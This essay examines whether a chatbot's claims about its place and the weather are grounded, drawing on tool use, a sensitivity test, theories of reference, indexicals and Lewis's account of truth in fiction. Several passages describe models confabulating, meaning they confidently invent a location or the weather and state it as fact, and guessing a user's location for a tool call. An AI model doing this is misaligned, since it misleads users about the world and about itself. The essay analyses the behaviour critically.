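# When a language model says where it is or what the weather is: grounding, invention and fictional worlds

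## How a sentence about place or weather can come out of a language model

A chatbot can write "It's a sunny afternoon here in Lisbon" in an ordinary conversation. A person in Lisbon who said this would have looked outside, and would have said something else on a wet day. The program behind a chatbot has no body and can't look outside, and the computers that run it may be on another continent. Its sentence can still depend on the weather in Lisbon if other software has given it a weather report. The sentence can also be a guess based on the climate, or a detail invented to suit a friendly character. Philosophers and engineers discuss this difference using the term "grounding", which here means a sentence's dependence on what it describes.

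### Weights, context and character

A large language model is a program that estimates which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every token that might follow the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "It's a", for example, "sunny" might have a probability of 0.2 and "rainy" 0.05 (the figures are invented). The rest of the reply continues from whichever token is drawn.

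A language model calculates its output from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives as input, including the conversation so far. Companies release new versions with new weights, but in the months between versions, rain in Lisbon doesn't change the weights.

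*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two phases of training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting these well requires both facts about the world and some model of the people who write about it. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document, in a sailor's voice as readily as a weather presenter's. In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. This Assistant is the assistant character, the speaker a chat model is trained to write as, with a name, manners and apparent opinions. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, though they are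 unsure how complete this account is.

Before the user's first message, the operator of a chatbot usually places a system prompt, which the user does not normally see. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps use it to supply up-to-date information such as the current date. The prompt for one model, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has a slot for the date and time and gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. It tells the model to answer questions about anything later as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the date in the slot. These prompts do not apply to the interface that outside developers use to access the same models, so a developer who wants the date in the context has to add it. A more recent edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* adds that the company publishes only one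 version of the prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. An operator can also write a quite different prompt. For example, a firm that lets holiday flats might begin with "You are Sofia, a local host in Lisbon."

A model can also get new information during a conversation through a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software whose result is added to the model's context. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* uses weather as its example. A developer describes a function called get_weather, which needs a location. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model outputs a request containing the function's name and "San Francisco, CA". The developer's code looks up the weather and sends the result back in a second request. The model, which never contacts a weather service itself, then uses the report in its context to write that it is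 15 degrees Celsius with partly cloudy skies.

A channel is any route by which information about the present situation reaches the model, such as tool results, date stamps and the user's own words.

### Four sources of the Lisbon sentence

Live data in the context is the source most like looking out of the window, because someone or something has measured the weather and the measurement has reached the model as text. The location is often the least reliable part. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may estimate the user's location from their internet address or use the location of their device, an option that is off by default. Saved memories of earlier chats may also influence a search. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another network, can affect the estimate. A user in Porto whose VPN connects through Lisbon might therefore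 receive an accurate weather report for Lisbon instead.

The model can also fill in a missing location. Asked "What's the weather?" with no location, a Claude model may call the weather function with "New York, NY". Anthropic reports that its Sonnet models are particularly prone to this and that its larger Opus models are much more likely to ask. The answer then gives real data for a place the model guessed. Anthropic also tries to prevent the opposite error. The prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 instructs the model to search for a suitable tool before telling a user that it has no access to their location.

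Even without live data, a language model has knowledge of climate and geography stored in its weights. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, argues that pre-training leaves models with world knowledge in their weights, and cites work that found some geographic knowledge there. Guidebooks, encyclopedias and holiday diaries repeat that Lisbon is in Portugal and has dry summers. A model that writes "sunny" about Lisbon in July from this knowledge alone will be right on most days. Later experiments on what models say about the weather measure how accurate this stored climate knowledge is.

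The user's words are another source. Someone who writes "I'm taking the kids to the beach at Caparica, can you suggest a picnic?" has given a good deal of evidence about both the place and the weather. That evidence can mislead, since the message may be about next Saturday or be part of a short story. Other remarks identify the place but not the weather, such as a complaint about the tram noise in Alfama, an old quarter of Lisbon.

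The remaining possibility is that the model invents the detail to suit a character or scene. The assistant character inherits much from human speakers. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the reply referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They think the model draws on personas from pre-training, many of them human, when it simulates the Assistant. A human making small talk always has a location and local weather to mention. When a chatbot presents such a detail as fact, this is usually called confabulation, meaning the confident invention of a detail to fill a gap. If the operator has asked the model to play Sofia the local host, the same sentence is part of the role, and whether it misleads anyone depends on what the guest takes Sofia to be.

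Shanahan and colleagues offer a way to detect invention. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. At the end, the player asks what the object is, then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that is also consistent with all the earlier answers, which shows that nothing had fixed the object in advance. The same test works on the Lisbon sentence. If the regenerated reply puts the speaker in Porto under light cloud, then nothing in the context had determined the place or the weather. A reply that stays the same proves much less, because the weights may make "sunny" by far the most likely word.

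One answer can mix all these sources. Suppose the system prompt gives the time as 3:10 p.m. on 14 July, the user has mentioned the trams in Alfama, and the model writes, "It's a sunny afternoon here in Lisbon." "Afternoon" comes from the timestamp, "Lisbon" from the user's remark and stored geography, and "sunny" from the month and the climate. "Here" comes from the character the model is playing, who talks like a local. The wording doesn't show which source each word came from, and a reader who checks the clock and finds "afternoon" correct still doesn't know whether it is sunny.

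### Why a model without a channel cannot track today's weather

If a user elsewhere asks a chatbot with no tools about the weather in Lisbon just after it starts to rain there, and nothing in the context reports the rain, the rain cannot affect the answer. The model's output distribution depends only on its weights and its context. The weights were set months ago, and the context contains the same text it would have contained on a dry afternoon. If "sunny" would have had a probability of 0.8 without the rain, it has the same probability with it. Random sampling makes replies vary, but the random numbers have no connection with the weather in Lisbon either.

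A more capable model may know the climate in more detail and infer more from a small hint in the user's message, but if there is no hint, the added capability doesn't help it work out where it is or what the weather is.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and has no access to the web or the current date. It names France, the 2018 winner, as world champion. They compare this to a knowledgeable person speaking "from the standpoint of 2018". A world title lasts about four years, so a model's stored answer can stay correct long after training ends, but an afternoon's weather changes before any developer could train a model on it.

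In a thought experiment by Lyre, a man called Papageno has grown up in a bare room with no direct contact with the world, but he has newspapers, books, radio and a telephone. Lyre considers his situation essentially the same as that of current language models. The comparison is fair for general knowledge, but for today's weather it matters which of these sources he has. Papageno can work out from books alone that July in Lisbon is dry, but to find out today's weather there he could telephone someone in the city. A model without tools, whose user gives no clues about the weather, is like Papageno with books but no telephone.

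### The sensitivity test

Whether a sentence tracks a fact is a question about what the model would have written had the fact been different. A sensitivity test puts a number on it. For the Lisbon sentence the number is

P(says "sunny" | dry) − P(says "sunny" | wet),

the share of dry days on which the model writes "sunny" minus the share of wet days on which it does so. A score of 1 means that the word follows the weather perfectly, and a score of 0 means that it is equally common in both kinds of weather.

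In an invented city, 70% of days are dry. A model that always writes "sunny" is right on 70% of days, but its sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0 because it writes "sunny" on every dry day and every wet day. Another model reads a weather service and is right on 95% of dry days and 95% of wet days. It writes "sunny" on 95% of dry days and 5% of wet days, so its sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The two models differ by 25 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.90 in sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

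A model whose context holds only the date and the city falls between these two. Suppose half the year is a dry season, in which 90% of days are dry, and the other half is a wet season, in which 50% are, so the yearly average is still 70%. The model writes "sunny" throughout the dry season and "rainy" throughout the wet one. Over the whole year, it writes "sunny" on 0.45 / 0.70, or 64.3%, of the dry days and on 0.05 / 0.30, or 16.7%, of the wet days, which gives a score of about 0.48. Within either season, the score is 0 because the model gives the same answer whatever the day's weather.

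| Invented model | Days right | "Sunny" on dry days | "Sunny" on wet days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "sunny" | 70% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Writes "sunny" at random, 70% of the time | 58% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Date and city only, whole year | 70% | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.476 |
| Date and city only, dry season | 90% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Date and city only, wet season | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
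| Reads a weather service | 95% | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |

Over the year, the model with the date and the city is right no more often than the one that always writes "sunny", so counting correct answers would not reveal the difference between them. The count would also make the model with the date and the city look too good in summer, when 90% of its answers are right but none depends on the day's weather. Comparing a model's answers on dry and wet days at the same time of year would show whether they depend on the day's weather.

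A little algebra shows where any sensitivity must come from. Write c for a possible context. Since the reply depends on the weather only by way of the context, the score equals the sum, over all contexts c, of

P(says "sunny" | c) × [P(c | dry) − P(c | wet)].

If every context is as common on dry days as on wet ones, each bracket is zero and so is the total. Over a year, a date stamp makes some brackets nonzero, because dry days are more likely to have July stamps. Users who mention umbrellas have the same effect. Even a chatbot with no tools can therefore get a modest score across many conversations from what its users say.

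The test measures only tracking. A chatbot that always replies "I can't check the weather" never writes "sunny", so it also scores 0, but it misleads nobody. A low score counts against a system only when it states the weather as a fact.

An engineer can run the test in two ways, which can give different results. One is to keep the conversation fixed, swap the tool result from dry to wet and see whether the reply changes. The other is to record replies over many days and compare them with a weather station. The sample code in Anthropic's tool guide contains a fixed string, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", with a note to replace it with a real lookup. If a developer forgot to do so, the chatbot could pass the swap test but would fail the comparison with the station, because it would report 15 degrees whatever the weather.

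### Three senses of grounding

That forgotten string also exposes an ambiguity in the word "grounded", which writers on language models use for three different relations.

Philosophers often use "grounding" to mean reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding, including referential grounding, which is whatever makes representations "hook onto the world". In this sense, the question is whether "Lisbon" in a model's output names the city. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen describe the worry that a model trained on language alone has never touched or tasted an apple, so it is unclear how its word "apple" could be about apples. Lyre replies that models have an indirect causal grounding, since the people who wrote the training text were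 in contact with the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise holds that a model could acquire reference only through the traces that human referring has left in language. Which theory of reference is correct, and what it implies for "I" and "here", is a separate subject. "Lisbon" may name the city even in a sentence about its weather that the model would have written whatever the weather was.

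For a weather report, the relation that matters is dependence on present facts, which the sensitivity test measures. "Grounding" without a qualifier means this dependence, whether or not the system understands what it reports. A ten-line script that prints "sunny" whenever a rain gauge is dry would do well on the test, though few people would say it has a concept of Lisbon.

Engineers who build question-answering systems commonly call an answer grounded when it follows a supplied text. The survey *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) describes grounding as linking concepts to context, which in language processing is often a knowledge base, images or discourse. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, distinguish factual answers, which match the world, from grounded answers, which are consistent with the information in the prompt. To separate the two, they generated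 paragraphs that contradict known facts, including one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that then answers "Rome" is grounded in this sense but wrong about the world. The reply from the chatbot with the forgotten string is also grounded in this sense, because it follows the text the chatbot received, although that text has no connection with the weather.

The experiment by Monea and colleagues also shows that a model's answer doesn't always follow the text in its context. Each question offered two options, the paragraph's false claim and the true fact, so random guessing would pick the false claim half the time. When told to rely only on the paragraph, the small model Mistral 7B chose the false claim in 92% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 28%. Without that instruction, the figures were 90% and 1%. These models date from 2023, and the paragraphs contradicted facts that the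 models had learned well, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot would overlook a weather report. But a reply depends on the actual weather only if the rain gauge's reading reaches the context and the context then affects the reply. A chatbot could receive "heavy rain" from a working weather service and still write that it is a sunny afternoon in Lisbon.

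## Whether a model's place names, its "I" and its "here" refer to anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, as "Lisbon" refers to the city when a resident uses it. If they don't, a model that writes "It's a sunny afternoon here in Lisbon" during a downpour hasn't written anything false, because its sentence makes no claim about the city. The word "here" raises a further problem, because it normally refers to the speaker's location and it is unclear whether a chatbot has one.

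### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. This is the symbol grounding problem, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* retells his main illustration. A learner who knows no language receives a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads the learner to other strings, but nothing in the dictionary connects any of them to a thing outside it. Similarly, a Portuguese dictionary might explain "Lisboa" as the capital of Portugal and "Portugal" as the country whose capital is Lisboa, and the learner could keep looking up both words without ever finding out that the city exists.

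Harnad aimed this argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and proposed connecting their symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties one representation to another, without explaining how the sensory representation comes to be about anything. They also think the problem returns for language models, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that words found in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors record how words relate to other words, as the dictionary does.

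Bender and Koller, two computational linguists, made a similar case against language models in 2020. In their story, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. If one of them asks about the weather on the other island, the octopus can send the kind of reply that usually came back, such as "sunny here too". It has never been ashore, and its signals seem to mean something only to the castaways.

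Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked a question about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. With that change, no reply from the octopus could count against the argument. The argument then rests on an intuition about what meaning requires. Bender and Koller hold that it requires an intention to communicate, which the octopus lacks.

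### Reference through a word's history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen start from a different pair of cases. At a picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this.

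Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him apart from Gödel. The only sentence he has read about Peano is false, and its description fits Gödel. His message is still about Peano, or it wouldn't be a mistake about him. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the history of the name. Luke picked it up from a text whose writer picked it up from other people, and the chain of use leads back to Peano. Their explanation draws on externalism, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this view, reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech". The statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" still means the tree that experts call a beech.

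This gives Mandelkern and Linzen an answer to the dictionary argument. The words in a model's training text are more than bare shapes, because people who lived in Lisbon, mapped it or read about it wrote "Lisbon" to talk about the city. The word has that history whether or not the model has any access to it. On this view, a model that writes "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" has made a mistake about Lisbon, as Luke did about Peano.

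The answer works only if the model belongs to the community that uses the word. Contact with the text can't be enough, because a photocopier has that too. Membership might require the ability to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "It's raining in Lisbon" to "It's raining somewhere in Portugal". Mandelkern and Linzen see no great obstacle to models doing this, since language models are best at learning connections between words.

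The intention requirement is harder. On a strict version, speakers refer to whatever fits their beliefs, but then Luke would be talking about Gödel. A looser version requires only that speakers intend, perhaps without thinking about it, to use the word as their community does, which small children seem to manage. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can do the same, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, by contrast, argues that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intention, and that deference to a community cannot replace intentions.

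Luke's case doesn't decide between these views. His word has the right history, but he also means to talk about the man in the article, so the case can't show whether the history alone would be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. When he writes about Peano, most people would accept that he refers to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and a reader naturally takes him to mean it, so his case can't show whether history alone is enough either.

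A printed guidebook has no intentions, but its "Lisbon" refers to the city because an author used the word that way. Rhee, in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains why comparing a language model to a guidebook doesn't settle whether the model's words refer. The model produces new sentences in response to new inputs, and no human wrote each of them. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the question of whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Someone could accept that the history of "Lisbon" is enough for the word to refer and still deny that there is a speaker, which matters much more for "I" than for "Lisbon".

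### Information and a standard of correctness

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the vectors inside the model as well as the words it produces. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection, and if learning or selection gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition accounts for the fact that representations can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything. Certain neurons in the visual cortex, by contrast, evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire without an edge in view.

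Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on testimony for the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it only because others have told them about it. A model's training text comes from people with direct or indirect contact with the world, so the model becomes another link in the chain of testimony. The text also preserves some of the world's structure. In experiments they cite, researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations with better than chance accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't treat this match as proof of reference, because it is easy to find some mapping between any two structures. For example, a pattern of dots that fits the cities of Portugal could equally fit a set of stars.

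The second condition is harder to meet for a model that has learned only to predict text. During pre-training, the correct token is whichever one came next in the document. If a tourist wrote in a diary that it was raining on a dry day, "raining" is still the correct prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. People rank several replies to the same prompt by norms that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that because ranking replies by truthfulness depends on how things are in the world, the language model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, and a false statement about Lisbon fails by that standard. They suggest more tentatively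 that examples in a prompt can set such a standard for one conversation.

Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and a tired rater may approve anything plausible. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a related worry by arguing that a system can have a function it often fails to fulfil, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. This deals with inaccuracy, but it leaves open whether the model has learned to state facts or to please raters. The two differ most where raters can't check, as with next year's weather in Lisbon. Training can still reward a habit, such as consulting a weather tool or admitting ignorance, and it can make a false weather report count as an error.

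Training a model on sensory data would not by itself make its words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a model that learns to continue those recordings. The model could generate a walk through Lisbon, with glare on the paving stones and the noise of the trams. They use the example to show that rich connections between words and sensory data differ from a connection between words and the world, since this model too has only recordings that people left behind.

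### Inherited grounding and referential profiles

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relation that matters for this problem, but considers the problem unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the problem. They compare two ways a person can answer a question, by consulting and interpreting reliable sources or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. People also have direct experience of the world, a connection the model lacks. The model works on text that people have already connected to the world, and for Floridi and colleagues this "inheritance is not possession". In their view, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that Paris is the capital.

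They express the comparison in terms of sets. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideal inquirer could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(h) be the set that the person reads off the model's output. The model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the answer is also available by the human route. Suppose it is raining in Lisbon and a model with no tools writes that it is sunny. Weather stations report rain, so the answer fails the condition. On the next dry day the same model writes the same sentence and passes. The condition therefore measures agreement on one occasion, as a count of correct answers does, and it can't show whether the answer depended on the weather. Floridi and colleagues partly cover this gap in a note, where they define hallucinations as unwarranted statements and allow that some may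 be true by accident. A lucky "sunny" is unwarranted in that sense, because nothing available to the model supported it.

Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a text-trained model's connection with Paris runs through other people. They disagree over whether such a second-hand connection is enough for the model's own states to be about the city. Floridi and colleagues list several ways in which people learn about Paris. One is reading documents by people who already have the connection, which is close to what happens in training. Others are looking at maps, visiting the city and talking with people who can hold a speaker to account. Someone who has never visited Paris can still use the experience of walking through another town to understand what they read, but a text-trained model has no such experience. This is a good reason to doubt that the model understands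 "Paris" as people do. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model refers to the city, because Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* proposes that people refer by means of a "referential profile", an organised set of abilities to distinguish a thing from its neighbours, draw inferences about it, accept corrections and continue a conversation about it. Rhee, who wrote the paper, thinks that a word's history and the image of a word hooked to an object both leave too much out. Because nobody can look inside another person to find a link between "Paris" and the city, people judge whether someone is talking about Paris from how they use the word, including whether they can keep Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues that training turns the traces of such use into numerical patterns, and that context then selects among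 them. The word "Louvre" in a prompt favours the French city, and "Texas" favours the Texan one. He calls any reference that results derivative, because it comes from human practice and involves no perception or memory of the place.

Researchers can test this proposal. There is a Lisbon in Maine too, and a model with a good profile for each town should identify which one the user means, answer consistently and accept a correction. Success wouldn't refute Floridi and colleagues. They already accept that models pick up systematic relations between words, but they attribute those relations to the people who wrote the training text.

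### How a name can refer when the weather report tracks nothing

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Lisbon" in a model's output refers to Lisbon because a chain of use that began centuries ago reached the model's training text. Rain that starts this afternoon, after training ended, is not part of that chain, so "It is sunny in Lisbon" can be about the right city and still fail the sensitivity test. Similarly, an old postcard that reads "Sunny in Lisbon!" is about Lisbon but is no guide to today's weather there.

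The sentence can be wrong partly because its words refer to something. Rain in Lisbon, for example, can make a sentence false only if that sentence is about Lisbon.

Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that, since their first draft of April 2023, models have become more capable, more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools. A weather tool can make a model's report about Lisbon depend on today's weather there, but "Lisbon" named the same city before anyone connected the tool. Someone who denies that the words refer must still distinguish the model with the tool from the model without it, because a traveller who relies on the first will stay dry more often. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* accepts that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from what models produce.

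### Who "I" is and when "now" is

The history of a word can't settle what "here" refers to in the same way. Millions of people in different places wrote the "here" in the training text, and no chain of use leads back to one of those places. Philosophers call "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, words whose meaning is roughly a rule. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, "here" to the speaker's place and "now" to the time of speaking. The rule works even if the speaker is lost. A passenger who wakes up on a night train and says "It's cold in here" refers to the carriage without knowing what country it is in. Saying "It's cold here in Spain" adds a claim about the country, which the passenger may get wrong. A model that writes "here in Lisbon" adds the same kind of claim.

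To apply the rule to a chatbot, we first have to identify the speaker. In the abstract of a talk, David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, considers several possibilities, including the abstract model, which many computers can run at once, and a hardware instance, a particular physical system that runs it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he rejects both and favours a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, which he calls a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, two people who use the same chatbot at the same time talk to different entities, and "I" refers to a different one in each conversation.

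*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports a comparison Chalmers uses to argue that such entities are real. An Amazon shopping cart runs on several machines around the world, but customers can put things into it and find them there later. It is a real virtual object even though no single machine is the cart. The comparison makes it plausible that a conversation can continue as one thing while its hardware changes, but it doesn't establish where that thing is. An engineer might say the cart is on certain servers, while a customer might say it is on the website.

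Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. That may be a serious omission for someone who wants to know what a chatbot is, but a question about location depends mainly on the mechanics.

"Now" is easier to interpret than "here", because the servers and the user share the same moment, apart from a short delay. If a model with no date in its context describes last year's government as the one in office now, its "now" still refers to the present, so the statement is out of date. But the time of day depends on the place. When it is 3:10 p.m. for a user in Lisbon in July, it is 7:10 a.m. in Oregon, so whether a chatbot on Oregon servers is correct to say "this afternoon" depends on what its "here" refers to.

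### Candidates for "here"

When a user asks a model "Where are you?", the true answer depends on which of five candidates "here" refers to. The cities in the table are invented examples.

| What "here" refers to | A true answer to "Where are you?" | Information the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre that computes the word | "In a data centre in Oregon" | The location of the server |
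| Several data centres in turn | "In Dublin for my last reply, in Frankfurt for this one" | A record of where each reply ran |
| The user's place | "With you in Porto" | The location of the user |
| A scene in a story | "In Lisbon", true only in the story | The role or the story |
| Nowhere | "I don't have a location" | No location data |

The data centre is an obvious candidate for what a chatbot's "here" refers to, since the word is physically produced there. But speakers aren't always where a machine produces their words. Someone who can't speak may type into a program on a distant server that turns the text into sound, and that person's "here" refers to their own room. This example weakens the case for the data centre but doesn't rule it out, because the person has a body in that room, while a chatbot has no body to locate it anywhere other than the server.

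If the speaker is a conversation thread, "here" may not refer to a single data centre. Chalmers notes in the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* that today's models run on distributed cloud infrastructure. A provider could compute one reply in Dublin and the next in Frankfurt, so "here" would refer to a different place in each message, and neither the user nor the model would have any sign of the move. A chatbot could in principle say truthfully where it is, but it could do so reliably only if the provider added the server's location to the context each time.

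A model's "here" could refer to the user's place, just as "You are here" on a park map refers to the spot where the map stands, even if the map was printed in another country. A car's navigation system uses the word in a similar way when it announces "Turn left here". If a phone assistant with a weather service writes "It's raining here, so take a coat", most users would take the sentence to be about their own street, and it could be true of that street. Of the real places in the table, this is the one that a chatbot is most likely to have information about. But the reading fits advice about the user's surroundings better than claims about the speaker's life, since a user in Porto who reads "I moved here ten years ago" would not take it as a statement about the phone.

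If an operator tells the model to play Sofia, a host in Lisbon, her "here" refers to Lisbon within the story, wherever the servers are.

That leaves the possibility that a chatbot isn't anywhere. Many philosophers think the number seven exists but has no location, and the same may be true of a conversation thread. "I" could then refer to the thread while "here" referred to nothing, and "It's sunny here" would make no claim about the weather in any real place. The objection is that a thread, unlike a number, starts at a particular time and stops if someone cuts the power, so it has some connection to physical places.

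Users ask "Where are you?" for different reasons, and the reason affects which answer is useful. Someone worried about privacy wants to know which country's servers hold the conversation. Someone looking for lunch wants to know whether the chatbot can recommend somewhere nearby. A lonely user may be asking whether a person is at the other end. A chatbot with no location data could reply that it is a computer program running on servers and that it doesn't know where they are. This can be true whether "here" refers to a data centre or to nothing, because the reply doesn't use the word.

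"Here in Lisbon" is not protected in this way. As a statement about the real world, it is true only if the servers that compute it are in Lisbon, or if "here" means the user's location and the user is in Lisbon. A chatbot that writes it without information about either location would be right only by coincidence, whatever "I" refers to.

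## How fiction mixes real and invented places, and whether a model's speech is fiction

A novelist in Oslo can write "It's a sunny afternoon here in Lisbon" while it is raining in Lisbon, and readers won't call the sentence a mistake, because they don't expect the novelist to have checked the weather. Some researchers describe everything a chatbot writes as the speech of a character, which would seem to make the same sentence from a chatbot more like the novelist's than like a false weather report. Whether the comparison excuses the chatbot's false statement depends on what makes the novelist's sentence fiction, and on how much of the real Lisbon a story set there contains.

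### Pretending to report

On a common view, storytellers pretend to assert things. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote most of the Sherlock Holmes stories as the memoirs of Dr Watson, but he wasn't trying to convince anyone that Watson existed. The philosopher David Lewis published a theory of truth in fiction in 1978, and in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) he came to see this pretence as one side of a game, in which storytellers pretend to pass on historical information and their audience pretends to learn it. The pretence deceives nobody because both sides understand the conventions.

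Saul Kripke objected that a story might come true by accident and still be fiction. For example, a real detective might have done everything Holmes does without Doyle knowing. Lewis replies that storytellers also pretend to know what happened. This part of the pretence would still be false, because Doyle didn't base his stories on the real detective's life.

A novel's weather can also match the real weather by accident. If the novelist would have written "sunny" on a wet day as well, the sensitivity test would show that the match was luck. But the test can't distinguish fiction from reporting. A novelist in Lisbon who copies the weather outside into each new chapter would pass the test, and the chapters would still be fiction, because the novelist isn't telling anyone what the weather is. A chatbot that writes "sunny" whatever the weather fails the test, but that alone doesn't make its sentence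 fiction.

### How much of the real world a story contains

There was no Sherlock Holmes, so "Holmes is a detective" can't be true in the ordinary way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people know such a claim isn't literally true but accept it in some derivative sense, though they wouldn't accept "Holmes was a plodding policeman" in that sense. Lewis treats "Holmes is a detective" as short for a longer sentence, which Jacquette gives as "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes is a detective" in *Truth and Fiction in Lewis's Critique of Meinongian Semantics*.

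The longer sentence is easy to check when the text settles the matter, but every story leaves most things out. A standard example is whether Holmes lived nearer to Paddington station or to Waterloo. Even if no story compares the distances, readers who know London can answer "Paddington", because Holmes lives on Baker Street and the real Baker Street is much nearer to Paddington.

Lewis explains this with possible worlds, complete ways that things could have been. Let W be the set of worlds in which someone tells the same story as known fact. Then "In the story, p" is true when

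some world in W where p holds is closer to the actual world than any world in W where p fails.

In every world in W, a detective called Holmes lives in Baker Street. In some of these worlds Baker Street runs past Waterloo, but the story doesn't require that change to London's map. The worlds that keep the real map are closer to the actual world, and in them Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo.

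Other stories can fill gaps in the same way. Lewis mentions a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire in the fiction regardless of how much of the evidence comes from the dragon's own tale and how much from other tales about dragons. A reader who does this combines several storytellers' accounts, as a historian combines sources.

The rule gives odder results when the author didn't know the facts. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed a rope to reach its victim. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the objection that the snake is a Russell's viper, which isn't a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope. If vipers in the story are like real vipers, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis points out that the text never quite confirms Holmes's explanation, so this reading is possible. A reader who dislikes it could measure closeness to what Doyle and his public believed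 about snakes instead of to the facts, and the viper could then climb the rope.

The choice between these two starting points also affects the weather in a story. Suppose a novel's heroine crosses Lisbon on 3 March 1931. The author never mentions the weather, but the city's records show heavy rain that day. If closeness is measured from the actual facts, it rains on the heroine, even though neither the author nor any reader had this in mind. If it is measured from what the author and readers took for granted, the weather in the story that day is undetermined. Either way, the author can make the afternoon sunny in the story by writing that it is.

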